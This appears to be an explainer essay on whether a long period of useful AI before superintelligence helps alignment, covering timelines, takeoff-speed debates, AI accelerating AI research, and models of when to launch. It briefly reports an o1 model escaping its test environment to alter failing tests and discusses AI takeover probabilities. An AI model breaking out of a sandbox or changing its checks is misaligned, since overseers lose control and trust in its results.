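# Does a long period of useful AI before superintelligence help or hurt alignment?

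## What does the question ask, and where do things stand?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. Many people who work on it are preparing for superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI will do useful, profitable work before anyone builds such a system, and researchers disagree about whether a longer period of this would make superintelligence easier to align. Optimists expect engineers to gain practice, governments to learn how to oversee the technology, and accidents to happen while people can still recover from them. Pessimists expect companies to grow rich on AI and resist limits on it, users to stop checking systems that usually work, and computing power to accumulate until a new method can use it all at once. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, argued in 2023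 that it would be safest for advanced AI to arrive soon and then improve gradually, partly because less spare computing power would have built up by the time it arrived.

### The main terms

Suppose a phone company trains a customer-service bot to reduce complaints, and the bot learns that complaints fall when callers can't find the complaints form. The bot is competent, but it has learned a goal that nobody at the company wanted, which is a failure of alignment. Someone would notice and retrain the bot, but the overseers of a system smarter than them in every subject may be unable to do either. Researchers therefore want reliable alignment methods before such a system exists.

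Narrow AI is useful at a limited range of tasks. A spam filter is narrow, and so was AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go and could do nothing else. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) offers a practical test, which is that a narrow system typically needs people to reprogram it after a small change of task or setting. A general system can take on most cognitive work. A general system at about human level is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but there is no agreed bar for it. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, while OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

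A narrow AI system can be highly capable and can act without waiting for instructions, though in ordinary talk "narrow" suggests otherwise. At Google DeepMind, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, graded AI separately on generality (the range of tasks), performance (how it compares with skilled adults) and autonomy (how far it acts on its own). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) notes that AlphaGo counts as "Virtuoso Narrow AI" on their scale, which means it performs at or above the 99th percentile of skilled people in a single domain. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as broad but, on most tasks, only equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person. Autonomy also varies independently of the other two. A spam filter acts all day without human approval, while a chatbot with far wider abilities may only answer questions.

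An AI system's range of tasks, level of skill and autonomy affect safety in different ways. Strictly, "narrow" describes only the range of tasks. A superhuman Go program threatens nobody, but a broad system of middling ability can already spend money, delete files or mislead a supervisor if people let it act alone. Morris and colleagues add that the order in which skills arrive may matter, since a system that masters chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics could be dangerous.

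A timeline is how long it takes from now until AI reaches a stated level. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In an essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe a fast takeoff as lasting months, weeks or days, and a slow one as lasting years or decades. The pre-superintelligence period includes both the time before human-level AI and the takeoff. If AI became valuable in 2012 and superintelligence arrives in 2040, the period lasts 28 years whether the takeoff lasts ten years or two weeks, though safety researchers would much prefer ten years.

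The period has no sharp boundaries. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, March 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers cannot say at which step they entered it, but they can all agree later that they are above it, which stands for reaching superintelligence. The start of the period is also defined economically (people pay for AI), while the end is defined by technical capability. Morris and colleagues point out that a capable system may produce no economic value for legal or social reasons, so a system could be capable years before it earns any money.

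Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that companies use to train and run AI. An overhang is a stock of unused compute, methods or money that would let AI capabilities jump once companies can use it. For example, if companies keep building data centres while a rule or a missing idea stops them from training stronger models, they can train a much stronger one soon after that obstacle is gone.

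### Long compared with what?

Most people who ask the question are comparing a long useful period with a short one. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2028 in one world and in 2060 in another. The later world has had more research and regulation, but also more profits, data centres and reliance on AI. It is also harder to predict. Forethought's essay describes what could change by 2035 alone. The leading companies may be different, perhaps after a financial bubble has burst. The core technology may be different too, given that large language models did not exist nine years before the essay was written. China may have overtaken the West in chips, and unemployment may have reached double digits. People who warn about AI catastrophe may have lost their audience after years without one. Anyone comparing the two worlds has to weigh all of these changes together, and some of them are close to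 random.

A cleaner test fixes the date of superintelligence and varies only whether AI is useful before then. In one scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2060 and AI stays a laboratory curiosity until shortly before. In the other, it arrives the same year, but AI has been answering phones and writing software since the 2020s. Mathematicians have the same number of years to work on theory in both. The second scenario also has real systems to experiment on, and an industry with customers, lobbyists and factories. The experiments could help a great deal because, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord note, safety work done before people know what form advanced AI will take may not help with the problem they eventually face. But the fact that research takes time is not in itself a reason to want useful AI, since researchers would have the same time without it.

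Two equally long periods of useful AI can also last for different reasons. Progress may be slow because nobody knows how to take the next step. Alternatively, companies may know how, or nearly know, but a law, a treaty or an agreement among them caps capabilities. Under a cap, compute and methods can accumulate, and a government that changed its mind could release them within months. Chips can also accumulate during a scientific stall, but progress would still require the missing idea. The advantage of a cap is that people can set it at the most dangerous stage and make lifting it depend on a safety test, whereas a scientific obstacle ends whenever somebody solves it.

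### December 2026

For most of the history of AI, a long period of useful AI would have meant a long period of narrow AI. *Generative AI vs. AGI* said in 2023 that, until very recently, every AI system in practical use had been clearly narrow. General models have since taken over much of the work that narrow systems did. A single model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google can translate a contract, debug a program and explain a tax form, which used to take separate products. Businesses in most industries now pay for such models. In February 2026, *Nature* published an argument that the best of them already count as AGI. Ord sets the bar a bit higher but grants that the point is debatable.

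People sharply disagree about how much of the period remains, and the dispute intensified on 5 November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on an unusually close look inside the company. Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR wrote that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

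The boldest forecast to come out of it is from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario "AI 2027". On 10 November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast dates for two milestones:

- A *superhuman AI researcher* exists roughly when a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. All the forecasters think this will likely happen in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development by a substantial amount. Three months earlier the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave it even odds of arriving before 2029.
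- *Top-expert-dominating AI* is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

A superhuman AI researcher would be narrow but very capable and highly autonomous, so narrowness alone is little reassurance. The second milestone is either just short of superintelligence or already there, depending on how large a gap "far exceeds" requires.

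Lifland and colleagues start from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic was about twice the historical rate. METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had made progress about 1.7 times faster, which is close to 80% of a doubling on a multiplicative scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance to a figure that high by November 2026. They then projected when the superhuman researcher would arrive. A straight-line extension of recent progress in research judgement gave July or September 2027. Extending Anthropic's own figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending what staff reported about their productivity gave mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs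 that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence because most of the projections draw on data from the same company.

Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but disputed the forecast two weeks later in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Tadepalli argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research, and that AI that beats experts at everything may require data from other fields, which could be slow to collect. Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused so much of the speed-up, since Anthropic has probably given its researchers more compute for experiments too. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. Tadepalli calculates that even a factor of 7 would imply that the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give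 up its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount, which implies a factor of about 1.3. This probably understates the whole effect, because the question compared the newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, but it is still far below the Anthropic figures.

Other responses fall in between or further out. The AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also reports, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Naam (2026) is more sceptical, and in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares popular projections of how long a task AI can complete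 with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the projections were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

Larger panels expect a longer wait. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. If it does happen, the median expert gave a 25% chance that it comes by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters' median year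 was 2047. The AI Futures Project expects its second milestone decades sooner, even though that milestone requires more skill, so different definitions cannot explain the gap. The panel answered six months before METR's report and may have underestimated the pace of progress. The experts' median forecast was that by the end of 2026 the best AI would reliably finish software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes while the survey was still open.

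In Forethought's essay, Ord refuses to pick a side in this disagreement. He argues that when so many informed people disagree, making a narrow forecast means being nearly certain that one's peers are wrong. The forecasters are also less certain than their headline years suggest. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then, and his 80% range ran from 2027 to beyond 2050. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world if misaligned, and that doubles the pace of scientific progress, is 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He kept that median in a July 2026 interview with Wiblin, but would not rule out nine months.

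The November evidence is a good reason to move probability towards the next few years, but a weaker reason to narrow the range. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) found that nearly everyone it tracked moved their dates later during 2025, and that everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. One group's dates jumped by more than a year within three months, and it has not settled why its model went wrong, which gives some support to Ord's side of the argument.

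### If "decades" proves wrong

If the AI Futures Project is right that the period has a year or two to run, much of it has already happened. Companies began to invest heavily in neural networks after 2012, when a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, so the world has had about fourteen years of increasingly useful AI. People can already examine the record of those years to see whether they left alignment researchers better placed than a shorter period would have.

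Progress may also stall. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives a 20% chance that the panel will not agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and Ord gives about a 10% chance of a wait of more than a century. If progress stalled today, offices, schools and laboratories would still have general AI systems for decades, and companies would have data centres they had sized for continued growth.

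Some plans would lengthen the period on purpose. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, or at least a substantial slowing, followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to align a superhuman AI researcher. Anyone who supports such a plan is betting that extra time at roughly the present level of AI capability would do more good than harm. The plan would also cap capabilities, which were mostly uncapped in the years since 2012, so experience from those years may only partly apply.

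## How does narrow AI turn into more general AI, and how fast?

If narrow AI could do most useful work, people could benefit from AI for a long time without facing the hardest alignment problems. Hospitals, banks and laboratories would buy separate systems for separate jobs, and few customers would need anything more general. The engineer Eric Drexler worked out how such a world might develop. The essayist Gwern Branwen had already argued that customers would want something other than narrow systems.

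### Services or agents?

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected to picturing superintelligence as one mind that pursues its own goals, a picture researchers had borrowed from an idealised model of human decision-makers. Drexler started instead from what AI systems do today, which is provide services by performing tasks for people. These tasks are limited. For example, a translation system translates the document it receives and then stops, and its task gives it no reason to try to influence who governs the country.

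In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, slides for a January 2019 workshop, Drexler (2019) describes how such services would lead to general ability by automating AI research. He treats AI development as another set of tasks to automate. As developers automate them, AI technology starts to improve AI technology. Eventually some services develop other services, so a customer who needs a new ability can order it. The whole collection can then do what people expect of a general agent, though no single service has to be a general agent. Companies would still sell agents as one of many products.

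This arrangement would make alignment easier. A company looking for a new drug might use one service to propose molecules and another to predict their side effects, while its chemists decide what to make. Engineers could test each service on its own job and check it against a rival. But nothing in the arrangement makes progress slow. Drexler expected AI to automate AI research, the same process that leads others to predict a fast takeoff.

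Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that AIs that act by themselves (agents) will outcompete those that only compute and inform while a person approves and carries out every action (tools). Human approval takes time and adds wages, so a program that recommends share trades to a person will lose to one that trades by itself in milliseconds. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which experiment to run, what to read next and how long to think, while a tool learns from whatever data people give it. Developers can improve each of these choices through reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results.

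### What happened after 2019

The best case for narrow AI is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence. DeepMind used it to predict the shapes of more than 200 million proteins, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. DeepMind had decades of laboratory measurements to train it on and a clear way to score its answers. AlphaFold also didn't need to act, because biologists can use a predicted shape as soon as they read it. A general agent that needs a protein's shape can run AlphaFold, much as Drexler would have expected.

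In mathematics, by contrast, a general model did better than the specialised systems that came before it. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, two specialised DeepMind systems reached silver-medal standard, but people first had to translate the problems into a formal language, and some solutions took up to three days. A year later, a version of Gemini, DeepMind's general model, reached gold-medal standard. It read the problems in ordinary English and finished within the four and a half hours that the human contestants had.

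Early language models were close to Branwen's tools. They learned most of what they knew by predicting text that people had written, which involves no action, so Branwen seems to have overestimated how much of an AI's intelligence would have to come from acting. The economic half of Branwen's argument has held up better. In 2023 hobbyists put GPT-4 in a loop that let it choose its own next step, and it mostly got stuck. Companies then used reinforcement learning to train models for long tasks, and by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were selling agents that could read a body of code, edit it and run the tests. According to *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, companies build agents because it makes business sense and users want them. The supplement also describes how OpenAI's o1 model broke out of its test environment to fix tests that were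 not working.

A narrow system can last where the data are special, the score is clear and the answer is valuable even if the system takes no action. Much office work has none of these features, and general models have taken over there. Companies still sell narrow products, such as a legal assistant that only answers questions about contracts, but many of these are general models instructed to stick to one subject. The company can change those instructions in an afternoon, so a world full of narrow products may be much closer to general AI than it looks.

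### Will the last step be gradual?

General models have improved year by year, which might suggest that superintelligence will arrive gradually too. Christiano (2018) made the best-known case for this in *Takeoff speeds*. He defined takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within one year. World output now grows by roughly 3% a year, so it takes about 23 years to double. A four-year doubling needs growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. In a slow takeoff, people would therefore live for several years in an economy that AI has visibly transformed before growth becomes explosive.

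Christiano expected this mainly because a slightly worse version of something is easier to make than the thing itself, so somebody will usually make the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would still be very powerful. If the best system could double output in a year, its predecessor might raise growth to 50%, and Christiano expected years rather than months to pass between the two. During those years, alignment researchers could work on systems almost as capable as the ones they feared.

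Yudkowsky, who has argued since the 2000s that AI could improve very suddenly, replied that some processes have thresholds. He has often used the example of a nuclear reactor, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes an average of 0.99 further splits, but grows until something stops it if the average is 1.01. Similarly, an AI that can almost improve itself may be only a modest product, while a slightly better one may set off a long chain of improvements. Human evolution is another example. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans built cities, and there was no long period beforehand in which chimpanzees built simpler ones.

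Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* follows the dispute through several years of posts and chat logs. Christiano answers the chimpanzee example by arguing that evolution was not selecting for the ability to make technology, so a large improvement could come late by chance. AI companies, he argues, are searching for such improvements and would normally find the smaller ones first. Yudkowsky also doubted that AI would raise world output much before superintelligence, because regulators, licensing boards and slow customers would keep early AI out of most of the economy. Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

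Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, take the point about slow customers much further in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing a method, building products on it, and adopting those products, which depends on how quickly organisations change. Factory owners had electricity for decades before it made them much more productive, because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. For similar reasons, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, with the slowest adoption where mistakes can kill people.

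Their argument is strong for hospitals but weaker for AI companies. A hospital that changes how it diagnoses patients needs clinical trials, approval and new insurance arrangements. An AI company that wants its model to write training code needs no outside permission, and its staff can test the result the same day. So AI could speed up AI research for years before it changes most other work.

If that happens, world output is a poor guide to how long alignment researchers have to study systems just short of superintelligence, because that depends on how fast AI's abilities grow. Suppose an AI company builds superintelligence in 2028, but it takes until 2035 to build enough factories and robots for output to double in a year. Output might well double over the four years before that, and the takeoff would then be slow by Christiano's test. But superintelligence would still have arrived in 2028,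 and researchers would have had little time to study the systems just before it.

Even on that measure, gradual progress can be fast. The AI researcher Tom Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them, and that it would be significantly superhuman within another year. Astral Codex Ten compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though it has no sudden jumps in height.

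### A long wait can end in a short takeoff

The date superintelligence arrives and the length of the takeoff can vary independently, so a distant date doesn't imply a slow takeoff. The years in this table are only illustrations.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Short timeline** | AI reaches human level in 2027 and superintelligence in 2033. Researchers have little time before human-level AI, but six years to study it. | AI reaches human level in 2027 and superintelligence in 2028. Researchers have little time at either stage. |
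| **Long timeline** | AI reaches human level in 2045 and superintelligence in 2060. Researchers have decades to prepare and then fifteen years with human-level systems. | AI stays below human level until 2059 and reaches superintelligence in 2060. Researchers have decades with weaker systems and one year with the kind that matters most. |

The length of the wait and the length of the takeoff are rarely independent, since one cause can affect both. For example, a long wait could make the takeoff faster if it lets companies stockpile unused chips. But nobody can infer the length of the takeoff from the length of the wait. AI has been increasingly useful for about fourteen years, which is compatible with every cell in the table. Someone who supports a longer useful period because it would give people time to study nearly superintelligent systems is hoping for a slow takeoff (the left-hand column),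 which a later date alone would not provide.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

A fast takeoff would most likely begin inside AI companies, as their systems take over more of the work of building the next ones. Evidence of this is now available, mostly from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That is much faster than factory owners adopted electric motors, which took decades.

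But the figure came from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and a share of the work is different from a gain in speed. Suppose the 26% refers to working time, the tasks follow one after another, and Claude does its share instantly. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole job would be done only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). Any larger gain would have to come from Claude helping people with the work they still lead.

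METR's November assessment tried to measure directly how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. The index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

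Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* what a doubling would mean for individual researchers. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of the computing power used to train it and the efficiency of the software, so their growth rates add together. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, all of the extra speed has to come from software. If software used to account for half of all progress, it would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, and if it used to account for two-thirds, two and a half times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

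Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, in which case the rate of software progress is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by experimental compute:

software progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute)

If compute for experiments stays on its previous trend, making software progress two to three times faster requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that the labour multiplier needed today is about ten. That would be like each researcher doing ten days of work every day.

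The result depends heavily on how much Anthropic's other inputs grew. If the company also doubled its experimental compute relative to its old trend, which is roughly what Tadepalli suspects, only half as much extra labour is required under the same formula. If AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, the required gain in labour falls further, and quite sharply, because the formula squares the acceleration.

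METR's starting figure is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is an error in the baseline.

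Outsiders who look only at released models see even less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public record could show a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, with ordinary progress before and after it, but that reading is hard to sustain once Anthropic's internal models are included. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further. A forecast of fast takeoff depends on this claim more than any other, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it.

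The finding matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for when AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress, meaning roughly twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

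By contrast, Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research, although AI was automating some parts of the work. The news site Decrypt reported that month that AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. DeepMind's internal measure of capability had risen steadily, and the company attributed its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

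Within two months, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed. He told the *Financial Times* on 29 November that AI helping to build its successors had been a major factor in the quality and pace of the Gemini 4 models, four of which Google had released between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). Both accounts may be accurate. AI can help greatly with generating data and fixing code while experiments, decisions and computing power still set the overall pace, and the interview also covered three models released after the first. But Kavukcuoglu gave no measurement, and a company that has just released four products has reasons to sound excited. The October report is therefore better evidence of how fast DeepMind was moving, at least up to that point.

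Evidence from daily work also favours caution about forecasts of rapid progress. Naam compared forecasts with the tasks that AI completes inside OpenAI and Google, and found that the gap was widening. From June to October, the length of task that AI could reliably finish at OpenAI grew much more slowly than either the "AI 2027" scenario or extrapolated benchmarks implied. Real research is messier than a benchmark, and a model that does well on tidy problems may still need constant help in a laboratory. Such a model could still speed up researchers, even if it could not do the research alone.

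### How long might takeoff last?

The acceleration could sustain itself or fade, and economists' models have a threshold similar to Yudkowsky's. Suppose AI does all the research, and each doubling of total research effort produces *r* doublings of software efficiency. If *r* is greater than 1, each round of improvement takes less time than the last, and progress can keep accelerating without any new chips. If *r* is less than 1, progress slows down because the easy ideas run out faster than the researchers improve. Davidson has a simple model of the first case, and Lifland and colleagues report that it gives superintelligence in about a year. That prediction depends on *r* being high enough, and nobody has been able to measure *r* at a company where AI does all the work.

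The AI Futures Project has also estimated the length of takeoff by comparing its "AI 2027" scenario with actual events. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, takeoff would last about eighteen months instead of twelve, from late 2027 to the middle of 2029. This estimate only stretches the scenario's timeline, so it depends on all of the scenario's assumptions. Before accounting for any help from AI itself, Lifland and Kokotajlo expected slower growth in computing power and staff to cause further delay.

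Later evidence pointed to faster progress. By July the forecasters put the pace at about 75%, which would shorten the takeoff to sixteen months. In November Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's figures that AI was already speeding up research by an amount that the scenario had placed five months later. On this one measure, progress had gone from behind the forecasters' scenario to ahead of it in nine months. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored other forecasts against eighteen months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and the public had also expected too little. Company leaders had expected slightly too much, and the advances they promised in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

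A record of underestimates is a reason to take forecasts of short timelines seriously, though it provides little evidence about *r*. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil gives this 20% chance even though his median date for full automation is 2040.

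Christiano now expects powerful AI much sooner than he did in 2023. In an interview with Patel that year (*Paul Christiano*), he gave very powerful AI a 15% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. When Patel interviewed him again on 16 November 2026 (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. He put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer to 10% than to 1%. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

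World output has not come close to doubling in four years, so the outcome he described would skip most of the transformed economy he expected in 2018. He may still accept the argument about slightly worse versions. Companies have released a long series of them, each a little better than the last, but they may improve much faster than the economy can absorb them. He had always put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three, and his view has changed most on how soon it could happen. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as seeing "very little chance" that such a fast transition would look smooth, which is why he wants developers to slow it down.

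## How much is an early year of safety work worth?

A year of delay gives alignment researchers another year to work, but it also exposes the world to another year of existing dangers. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk. State risk grows with time spent in a situation. Nuclear war is an example, since each year that countries keep large arsenals adds some chance of war. Step risk comes from moving into a new situation, such as switching on the first superintelligence. Waiting doesn't reduce step risk unless people use the time to make the step safer.

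A longer period before superintelligence therefore adds state risk automatically, but reduces step risk only if safety research works. If the research achieved nothing, a slower path would usually be more dangerous, because people would take the same steps and spend longer between them.

### When does waiting pay?

In 2021 Damon Binder worked out how long people should wait. Suppose that a safe superintelligence would protect humanity from every other threat. Humanity then has to survive until the launch and also survive the launch itself. The chance of doing both is

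e^(−mt) × (1 − p)

where *m* is the background hazard (the yearly risk of catastrophe from everything else), *t* is the number of years people wait, and *p* is the chance that a launch at that date goes wrong. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, summarises the rule that follows. People should wait until the proportional yearly gain in the chance of a safe launch has fallen to the level of the background hazard.

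Suppose the launch risk starts at 20% and falls at a continuous rate of 10% a year. In the first year it falls by about two percentage points, which raises the chance of a safe launch from 80% to 82%, a proportional gain of about 2.5%. If the background hazard is 0.2% a year, waiting remains worthwhile for about 23 years, until the launch risk is down to 2%. Waiting that long raises humanity's overall chance of success from 80% to about 94%.

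If the background hazard is 2% a year, the best wait is under two years, and the launch risk is still about 17% at that point. The overall chance of success barely rises above 80%. Waiting 23 years would lower that chance to about 62%, mainly because of a 37% chance of some other catastrophe in the meantime.

The more dangerous the period before superintelligence is, the less time it is worth waiting to build it. Useful AI can make this period more dangerous, for example by helping people build biological weapons, or less dangerous, for example by helping them develop vaccines faster.

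The rule also shows why governments may launch too early. A country that fears destruction by its enemies faces a higher hazard than humanity as a whole. If its hazard is 1% a year, it does best to launch once the risk falls to about 9%, while humanity, with a hazard of 0.1%, should wait until the risk is about 1%. A new safety method that cut the risk from 12% to 8% could therefore lead that country to launch when everyone else would want it to wait.

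### Early work may miss its target

In Binder's example, every year of research removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. Toby Ord argued in a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project that early research is likely to achieve much less than later research. Early researchers can't see the future clearly, so they may work on the wrong danger or take the wrong approach. Others might have solved the problem anyway, or later researchers might solve it more easily with better tools. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done then would have less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

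He wanted people to spend the early years on work that stays useful when plans change, such as training, recruiting, and gaining money and political influence. An hour spent recruiting early might produce a hundred hours of work later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a danger was real or give the field academic credibility.

Later developments give his argument some support. Large language models didn't exist in 2014, so anyone designing safeguards for a particular kind of AI was probably designing them for the wrong kind. But Ord also relied on a survey whose median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040, and he was planning for 25 to 35 years. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, the people and money gathered in 2014 will have had about half that time to grow. In *Broad Timelines*, he now argues for a portfolio of work that allows for both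 early and late arrival.

Useful AI helps researchers foresee which safety work will matter, provided that today's systems resemble the later ones. It may also bring in more researchers. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected that a slow takeoff could produce hundreds of times as much safety work as all the years before it, as the danger became obvious. They thought this later work would outweigh any advantage of starting early.

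Nate Soares, who is much more pessimistic about alignment, replies that some research needs serial time, meaning calendar time that extra people can't replace. His essay *A note about differential technological development* gives an example. Suppose aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of work. Large teams can do 900 of them in parallel, in pieces that take five years each. The other 100 consist of four problems that each take 25 years, however many people join. If AGI is 26 years away, then bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if all 900 person-years of parallel work get done in exchange.

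Soares thinks that many people can easily share the work of observing how today's models behave, but that the search for the right concepts for a theory of minds is harder to divide. In mathematics and physics, people have often moved beyond half-right ideas only after a new generation had grown up learning them. If alignment needs that kind of progress, an early year can be worth as much as a late one, because work that takes 25 years has to start 25 years before the deadline.

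But nobody has shown that alignment contains a 25-year problem. Ord accepted serial time as a reason to start early, but it was the factor he was least sure about, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. Engineers have built many reliable machines before anyone had a full theory of them. Soares's argument is strongest if alignment needs such a theory.

A commenter on Soares's essay guessed that each doubling of the time between understanding the basic shape of AGI and reaching strong superintelligence is worth 0.5–1% of the value of the future. On that guess, adding a year to a two-year period would be worth about 0.3–0.6% of that value, while adding a year to a fourteen-year period would be worth about 0.05–0.1%.

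Serial bottlenecks could also slow AI capabilities research. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers what happens if thousands of AI researchers can't usefully work side by side. The explosion in technology slows down or never happens, depending on how tight the limit is. Alignment researchers would then have longer to finish their serial work. But AI researchers could become smarter as well as more numerous, which might make each step quicker.

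### A burst of progress once AGI exists

Many alignment researchers expect to learn fastest when they can study the real system. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes racing but gives two reasons for this expectation. It is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems apply to stronger ones, and stronger systems may be able to do alignment research themselves. If progress in alignment depends on progress in AI, slowing AI also slows alignment, and an early year of safety work achieves little.

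Bostrom turns this idea into a model with several phases:

- Before AGI exists, researchers study weaker systems and make moderate progress.
- For some weeks or months after it exists, they make very rapid progress, because they can experiment on the system itself.
- For about another year, progress is still fast, with help from advanced AI tools.
- For several years after that, it falls back to roughly the rate before AGI, as the easier problems run out.
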